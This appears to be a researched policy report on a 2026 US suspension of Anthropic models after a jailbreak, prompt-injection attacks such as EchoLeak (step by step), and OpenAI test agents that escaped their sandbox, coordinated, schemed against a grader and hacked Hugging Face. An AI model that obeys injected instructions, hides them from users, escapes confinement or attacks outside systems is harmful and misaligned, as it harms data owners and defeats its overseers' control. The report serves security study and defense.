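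## The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Customers who have done nothing wrong can also lose access to a model because of a government order. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using them, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. The department withdrew its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

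### Three days from launch to shutdown

According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government hadn't objected.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to bypass some of the filters that distinguish Fable from Mythos 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies called officials about the model. Unnamed sources first described Amazon's role, and Anthropic later confirmed that the government had acted after learning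 of a report by Amazon's researchers.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to remove both models within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

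Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a republished Bloomberg report. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

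Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but the first round of talks ended without a deal. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). About 100 organizations regained access then. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned first on Anthropic's own platforms and slightly later for customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

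### Why "deemed export" fits a cloud model badly

American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. For example, if a chip factory in Arizona shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on its staff, it may need the same license as if it had mailed the designs to India, because she could take that knowledge home.

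A customer who uses Fable through the cloud receives its answers but not its weights, and Anthropic can close the account at any time. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the powers Lutnick cited were never meant for publicly available AI systems, especially those accessed through an API. He thought the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". It might also have violated the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as speech. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the order ended with these questions unresolved.

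The government could fairly argue that a hacker doesn't need the weights, because the hacker can keep any working attack code the model writes, even after losing the account. But nationality is a poor way to identify hackers. The order cut off a British bank's security team and, as written, would have let an American criminal keep using the models.

Such a rule is also very hard for a developer to apply to business customers. An insurer's software might send a claims letter to Fable and show the summary to a Canadian employee in Ohio. Anthropic sees only the insurer's API key and can't tell who reads the summary. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that deemed exports can include indirect use like this, through internal tools, agents and contractors. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would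 have needed each customer to vouch for everyone who might see an answer. Checking passports wouldn't have been enough, because the export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license. Anthropic's customers therefore could not have learned of the requirement in advance from a published rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that, unlike license applications, such letters don't require review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

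### How serious the flaw was

The government never gave a detailed public explanation of the danger, but its basic concern was reasonable. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too dangerous to sell to the public, and only Fable's safeguards kept ordinary users from the same abilities. If people could get past those safeguards easily and for many kinds of attack, Anthropic would in effect have released Mythos 5 to everyone.

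Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a government-approved list for Project Glasswing, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Amazon's report may have prompted an order that some officials already wanted. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risk.

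Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it got the model to do one kind of forbidden task rather than the wide range a universal jailbreak allows. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It added that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release anything, because no developer knows how to prevent all such jailbreaks.

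With Amazon's bypass, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If this is correct, barring foreigners from Fable did nothing to keep these particular results from China.

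The tests show that attackers could use other models to get what Amazon got from Fable. They don't show how much more an attacker could have got from Fable with the same method and more effort. Anthropic says the method allowed only routine defensive work, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and broadly agreed with Anthropic, though Anthropic had brought her in to assess it.

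Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing center examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Kessler had cited this center when a member of Congress asked who had analyzed the risk. If the center's testers did think so highly of the old safeguards, the emergency order is hard to explain.

The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's account of the flaw. The government had a better case for a short pause while it checked, and Anthropic made a pause harder by refusing to withdraw Fable voluntarily, as Politico reported. But an 18-day ban on all foreigners looks out of proportion to a flaw that let users do what other models already allowed.

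### The security executives' letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the order and calling for a more open and scientific way of judging such risks. Fortune (2026) counted more than 125 signers, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the National Security Agency. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) later reported nearly 150.

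The signers mainly argued that defenders need the abilities the government was worried about. An engineer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and often writes code that exploits the flaw to prove it is real. Foreign hackers wouldn't obey an American export order, so they expected the order to hurt defenders more than attackers. Chris Wysopal, a founder of the security company Veracode, said the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the developer and let it fix the problem.

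The signers knew the subject well, but many work in a business that benefits from access to strong models. Their argument is also weaker for Fable than for Mythos 5, because Fable's filters already blocked much of the defensive work they wanted to protect. Still, Moussouris correctly predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

### Amazon as investor, seller and competitor

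Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also sells Claude through Bedrock, so the order reduced its sales and threatened the value of its investment. But Amazon also develops its own models. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, says that Amazon is behind in building the best models, so a setback for the leading developer does it little harm.

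There is no good evidence that Amazon wanted the models shut down. Sources familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed his concern about every developer's models, including those of Anthropic's rivals. Amazon said publicly only that governments often ask for its advice about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. It is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable, according to Fortune (2026).

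Amazon was right to test a model it planned to sell to its customers, and ignoring a real danger would have been irresponsible. But officials received the warning from a company with money at stake on both sides, and they acted within about a day. A neutral body could have checked the finding first. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had called for a government clearinghouse that would probably check reported jailbreaks, but agencies were still setting it up.

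### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic made three promises, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists from a letter seen by Reuters:

- to look for security risks and address them before they cause harm
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

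Anthropic made more specific commitments of its own. It will give government testers early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It promised to help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

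Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for how severe a jailbreak is. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first. Such a scale would have given both sides specific criteria to debate in June.

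Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Anthropic's promise about future models also gives the Commerce Department influence over releases that don't legally require its approval.

As part of the deal, Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The filter also blocks customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

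### What customers lost and got back

Fable had been out for only three days, so few companies could have built much on it. The most exposed were companies whose software automatically used the newest Claude model, because their programs could fail even if no one had chosen Fable. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, but they were organizations looking for flaws in important systems. About 100 American organizations lost access to it for two weeks. Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, on 30 June.

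A 99.9% availability commitment allows about nine hours of downtime a year. Fable was down for more than 430 hours, almost fifty years' worth of that allowance. Such commitments often exclude outages caused by government orders, so a customer's contract may not cover a similar loss.

Anthropic offered customers modest compensation for the suspension. When Fable returned, Anthropic included it in several subscription plans for up to half of the weekly usage limit until 7 July, after which subscribers would have to pay extra. After complaints, it extended this access to 12 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic did not mention refunds in its announcement, and the extension did little for businesses that pay for each request. Some users also complained that the restored model refused basic biology questions and handled code less well.

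### The request to limit GPT-5.6

In late June the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI delayed the full launch. Sam Altman wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". The wider release followed in July.

This makes it less likely that the Fable order resulted only from the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, an official had told Axios that other developers' models weren't a national security threat because they didn't exceed the level Mythos had set. Either GPT-5.6 had reached that level or the government had lowered it, and customers couldn't tell which because there was no published standard.

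The executive order of 2 June created a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. But after the Fable order, developers had good reason to treat such a request as mandatory. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

A delayed launch harms customers much less than a withdrawal. A company waiting for GPT-5.6 could keep using its existing model, while one that had moved work to Fable had to move it again in an evening. Government review before release could therefore reduce the risk of sudden shutdowns, provided officials don't change their minds later.

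### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic had already lost a large customer to a government order that year. It held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

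On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had to remove all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days, and its contractors could no longer use them in Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the government relied on two laws, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts.

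In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that a company openly enforcing its contract terms was not one. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

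On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. That law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because this reading would let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing limits the government dislikes.

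The Pentagon was legitimately worried that Claude might refuse a task during a military operation. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, which is the stronger argument against extending the ban to contractors. But a contractor's use of Claude could also affect military work, and the majority accepted that the Pentagon needed to end all use of Claude at once instead of slowly reviewing each system.

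The ban remained in force in November 2026. Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court still hadn't decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request because it had reversed three earlier major rulings that favored the executive branch.

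### Depending on one supplier

The Pentagon was also too dependent on Claude. In June it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". It had given itself six months to stop using Claude, while Fable's customers got no notice before the suspension.

A backup helps only if the same event doesn't disable it too, and the two cases called for different backups.

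| Backup | During the Fable order | For Pentagon contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Another Claude model | Works | Barred from Pentagon work |
| The same Claude model through a cloud provider | Also suspended | Barred from Pentagon work |
| Another American developer's model | Works | Works |
| An open-weight model on the company's own machines | Works, but probably less capable | Works if the Pentagon allows that model |

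A second American supplier offers the best protection against trouble at one company, but less against a change in government policy toward all American developers. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of losing its best model to a government order in a given year. If these events are independent, a customer has a 0.25% chance of losing both models in the same year. If half of each supplier's risk comes from orders that cover every American developer, the chance is about 2.6%. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needs AI of its own.

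Switching models also takes preparation. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every tool that calls a frontier model, including tools bought from other vendors, and to check what each does when the model becomes unavailable. A bank may have tested its fraud checks only with Claude, or promised customers that their data would go to one named supplier. It can't safely move that work to ChatGPT an hour after Claude goes down unless it has already tested the checks there and revised any such promise.

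A second supplier also creates security risks. The company has another set of keys to protect, and another firm may handle its data. If the backup is an agent, it needs access to the same mailboxes and databases. A company that loses a tool for summarizing meetings is probably better off waiting 18 days than taking on those risks. But a hospital that uses a model to watch its network for intruders should have a tested backup, and staff who can do the essential work without either model.

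## Hidden instructions that turn a company's assistant against it

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an assistant reads. In 2025 researchers showed how much damage it could do in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the widely used assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

### How EchoLeak worked

Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw in Copilot in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains the attack step by step. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, it searches for relevant material and retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot then follows the email's instructions and puts the most sensitive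 information it has found into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's device tries to load the image, it sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

The attack got past three defenses. The researchers evaded Microsoft's filter for injected instructions by wording the email as a request to its human reader. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed one way of writing them. The chat window loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch material from anywhere. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

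Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that still needed the victim to click a link.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711) 9.3 out of 10 for severity, or "critical". The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or "high", according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. Aim published its findings in June.

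EchoLeak has no known victims. Microsoft said attackers hadn't gained access to any user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product, but only researchers are known to have carried it out. A victim would have seen almost no sign of the attack, so the public has to rely mainly on Microsoft's word that nobody else used it.

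### Similar flaws in ChatGPT, Gemini and coding tools

ChatGPT had a related flaw in 2025, called ShadowLeak. A crafted email could make its Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. The agent did this from OpenAI's computers, so the victim's company might have found no trace in its own security logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August, but in January 2026 researchers disclosed a variant called ZombieAgent. ZombieAgent could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which would let the attacker influence later conversations, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Reprompt, the attack in that article's title, didn't affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

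Google's Gemini had a similar flaw the same month. An attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. In many companies, the attacker could read that event. Miggo Security found the flaw, and The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports that it has since been fixed.

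Coding agents are attractive targets because they can run programs and often have access to passwords. In August 2025 the security firm Zenity showed that a malicious ticket in Jira, a tool for tracking work, could make the coding tool Cursor run code and leak keys from a programmer's computer. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes this and several similar demonstrations. Like EchoLeak, these attacks were all carried out by researchers, so they show what attackers could do but not how often they do it.

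### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question, and the text of any email or web page it has opened as a single sequence of tokens. It predicts what should come next from the whole sequence. No part of the model follows the user's instructions while treating the email's text only as data.

Programmers solved a similar problem in older software. Attackers used to type database commands into website forms, and poorly written programs would run them. Programmers now send the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. But a model has to interpret an email to summarize it, and it does this with the same mechanism it uses to interpret the user's request.

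Developers put markers around each part of the input and train the model to give the user's instructions priority over a document's. The model usually does so, but it learned this behavior from examples, and unusual wording can defeat it. A rule to ignore all instructions in documents wouldn't work either, because a programmer who tells an agent to "fix the problem in this ticket" wants it to follow the ticket, up to a point.

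### What an attacker needs to steal data

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. All the cases above meet these conditions.

| Flaw | Private data | Attacker's text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Emails and files the employee could open | An email | An image that loads automatically |
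| ShadowLeak | A Gmail inbox | An email | The agent's own web browsing |
| Gemini calendar flaw | Private meetings | An invitation | A new event the attacker could see |
| Cursor with Jira | Keys on the programmer's computer | A ticket | Code that the tool runs |

The theft requires all three. An assistant with no private data has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only what trusted colleagues write, an outsider can't instruct it. If it can't send anything out, an attacker who fools it still receives no data.

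But a useful office assistant tends to have all three. An employee who wants help answering a customer needs an assistant that can read the customer's email, look up the account and send a reply. Adversa AI's *Gemini Agent Security Risks* finds that Google's Gemini Agent combines the three in its default configuration. Adversa AI sells AI security, so it has an interest in reporting such risks, but the finding is plausible because a general-purpose agent has obvious uses for all three.

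The three conditions describe theft, but an attacker needs less to cause other damage. In another of Zenity's demonstrations, a planted customer record made Salesforce's Einstein assistant replace customers' email addresses with ones the attacker controlled. For this kind of sabotage, the attacker only needs to get text in front of an agent that can change something important.

### How often attacks succeed

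An attack that rarely works can still be likely to succeed if the attacker repeats it. An attacker might get 100 tries by sending one email to each of 100 employees. If each try independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time.

Repeated attacks on an assistant aren't independent of each other. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first try and 63% of the time within 100 tries. If the tries had been independent, the second figure would have been above 99%. Some situations are much harder to attack than others, and repeating a failed approach there doesn't help much. Buyers should ask for results at many attempts, because they can't calculate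 them from the first-try rate.

Three sets of tests published in 2026 give quite different impressions of the danger.

| Test | Who attacked | What the percentage counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, models of late 2025 | 464 people in a public competition | Successful tries out of about 272,000 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic's figures, July 2026 | Attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark | Successes within 15 tries | 2.0% (Claude Opus 5), 16.5% (Meta's Muse Spark), 20.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
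| Kurakin and colleagues, November 2026 | A team of AI agents | Scenarios broken within 320 tries | 34% (Gemini 4 Argon), 99% (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) |

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from several developers and the British AI Security Institute. In most scenarios, participants had to make an agent do something harmful, such as adding a secret way into a company's software, without revealing this in its final answer. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of tries against agents using ordinary software tools, 3.1% against agents operating a computer screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker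 doesn't necessarily need a new idea for each target.

Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for a single exchange, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a real attacker would often have to guess. But that bound holds only for attackers as skilled as the participants, and attackers have since gotten better tools.

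In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set 16 AI agents to attack Gemini 4 Argon in each of 100 scenarios. The agents saw how each try had gone, shared notes and improved on one another's attacks. When the attackers were weaker Gemini models, Argon resisted the attacks in every scenario for 150 tries. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, the attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios within the first 150 tries and in another 21 over the next 170. The attackers were still improving when they reached the limit.

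These figures come from tests in which the researchers switched off the defenses that Google puts around its models. The attacker's goal was a harmless but unrelated action, such as getting an agent that had just booked a tutoring session to record someone's blood pressure. A model might be more likely to refuse a request to send out passwords. In a smaller test with Google's defenses on, a similar attacker still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries. That attacker ran on GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download.

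Kurakin and colleagues also report that fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from the public competition succeed against recent Gemini models. A model can therefore resist almost all old attacks even though an attacker that adapts still succeeds a third of the time. A supplier's score means little unless the supplier also says which kind of attacker it tested against.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. The July figures that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* come from Anthropic and show its own model in first place. But Anthropic publishes more than its rivals. In mid-2026, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks and Google gave none for its Gemini 3 models, according to a VentureBeat comparison.

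The same model can also resist attacks better in one product than in another. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a computer through its screen, attackers got through 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 200-try figure to 57.1%. The coding result may therefore not hold when a company moves Claude from writing code to clicking through websites.

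### What the defenses cost

Training has made models much more resistant to hidden instructions. In a browser test without other safeguards, the attack success rate dropped from 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5, according to Anthropic. But more capable models aren't always more resistant. The same attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts because of its hacking skill, and 0.93% of the time against the cheaper Sonnet 5. This training may also make a model ignore instructions in documents that its user wanted it to follow.

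Filters scan text for injected instructions before the model reads it, or scan the model's answer for suspicious content. With safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted browser attacks in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a very good result, but it is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. EchoLeak's email got past a filter. Filters also flag legitimate messages. If a company receives 100,000 messages a day and its filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them, its assistant will miss 100 legitimate messages a day.

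Narrow permissions limit the damage when other defenses fail. Copilot could read everything the employee could read, far more than it needs to summarize a supplier's email. A company could block the assistant that reads outside email from payroll and contracts, and let a different one search internal files. Narrow permissions also limit the damage an agent can do if it oversteps when no attacker is involved. But an employee who asks "Does this invoice match our contract?" needs one assistant that can see both.

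*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked better permission systems for agents as the third most important priority in AI security. The paper discloses that one of its authors helped found a company that sells oversight tools for agents. The recommendation is still sensible, because permissions work even against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

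Human approval works best for rare and serious actions, such as paying a new supplier, and works badly for everything else. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds to check, the employee spends more than an hour a day checking requests and will probably soon start clicking "yes" without reading them. Approval probably wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak either, since no sensible product asks permission to display an image.

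The most thorough defense is to design the system so that untrusted text can't control it. In one such design, one model plans the work from the user's request and never sees outside text, while a second model reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks any attempt to send private data to a destination that came from outside text. Microsoft's FIDES tracks information in roughly this way, and Microsoft combines such measures with filters and with markers around untrusted text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

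A design like this can give guarantees because the protection no longer depends on the model's judgment. It would very likely have stopped EchoLeak. However, the agent can't freely do tasks in which the next step depends on the content of a message. If a customer writes "please send the documents to my accountant instead", the software can't distinguish this from an attack and has to block it or ask a person.

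Simpler hard limits also trade usefulness for security. Amazon fixed a similar leak in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links, and some users presumably missed them. Zenity complains that suppliers often loosen such limits under competitive pressure. Customers see every day that an assistant won't open links, but they may never learn that this prevented an attack.

Developers don't expect to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, calls it "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". But testing is getting closer to real conditions. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026 and has started a three-week program that pays people to attack agents in the form companies sell them, according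 to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Who pays when data leaks

Three companies may share responsibility for an assistant. The developer trains the model to resist injected instructions. The software vendor builds the product around the model, including the filters and the ways the product can send data out. The customer decides which mailboxes and databases to connect, and which actions need approval. Sometimes the developer is also the vendor, as with ChatGPT.

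Most of the loss usually falls on the customer. Business software contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost sales. If a company pays $200,000 a year for an assistant and an injected instruction leads to a leak that costs the company $5 million, it could recover at most $200,000 under such a contract, even if the supplier was clearly at fault. Large customers can often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, but small ones usually have to accept the standard terms.

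The customer may also have trouble showing that the vendor was at fault. The vendor could argue that its product worked as described and that the customer gave it too much access. EchoLeak would have been a fairly good case for a customer, because the flaw was in Microsoft's product and its default settings were vulnerable. A customer that had connected an agent to its payment system and turned off approvals would find it harder to blame the vendor. After an attack like ShadowLeak, the best evidence might be on the vendor's computers.

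Recovering money from the developer is even harder when a customer buys the assistant from a separate vendor. The customer normally has no contract with the developer, and the vendor's contract with the developer may have a similar limit. Developers also tend not to promise that a model's output will be correct or safe for a particular use.

The people whose data leaked deal first with the company using the assistant, and it has to answer to them. Under European data protection law, for example, a company that decides how to use personal data generally has to report a serious leak to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, even if the leak happened on a supplier's computers. The supplier must tell the company about the leak.

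This division gives suppliers less reason to adopt defenses that make the assistant less useful, since they would lose sales but pay only part of the cost of a leak. They still risk their reputation, and Microsoft itself paid to repair EchoLeak. Before signing, a customer can ask for a higher liability limit for data breaches, access to the supplier's logs and prompt notice of flaws. It can also decline to connect its payroll system to the assistant, which costs nothing and doesn't depend on winning a dispute.

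## Developers' test agents that broke into other organizations

A company can limit the damage from prompt injection by restricting what its own assistant can reach, but it can't set those limits on an agent that someone else is testing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a large website for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in a test.

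### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a target program with a known flaw. Under the instructions, the agent must use only that flaw to retrieve a "flag", secret data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet.

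Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible to solve as intended, because the flaw is real but doesn't lead to the flag. The benchmark's creators put the share at 30 to 40%, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had ever answered correctly. If both figures are right, models must have submitted correct flags for at least 70 of the impossible tasks, which suggests that some had cheated before.

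From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to succeed. Some of them used weaknesses in an internal service for installing software to reach one another and then the internet.

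### How 700 agents joined the attack

The agents turned the internal service into a message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents on it, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks without attacking anyone.

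The agents organized projects to fool the grader they imagined. One agent, while it was active, sent out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might help the rest. Agents running low on their computing budget sometimes passed their notes to a successor.

The agents were trying to get clues about the grader from Hugging Face. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials publicly visible online. The next morning, the same agent found a flaw in how the company's computers handled uploaded data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help exploit it. About 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined.

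According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production systems that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a connected group of computers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one system to administrator access across several groups of computers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Other customers were lucky that the agents were looking for something so specific, since they could have done much wider damage with their access.

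Early on 12 July, most of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### Who noticed, and when

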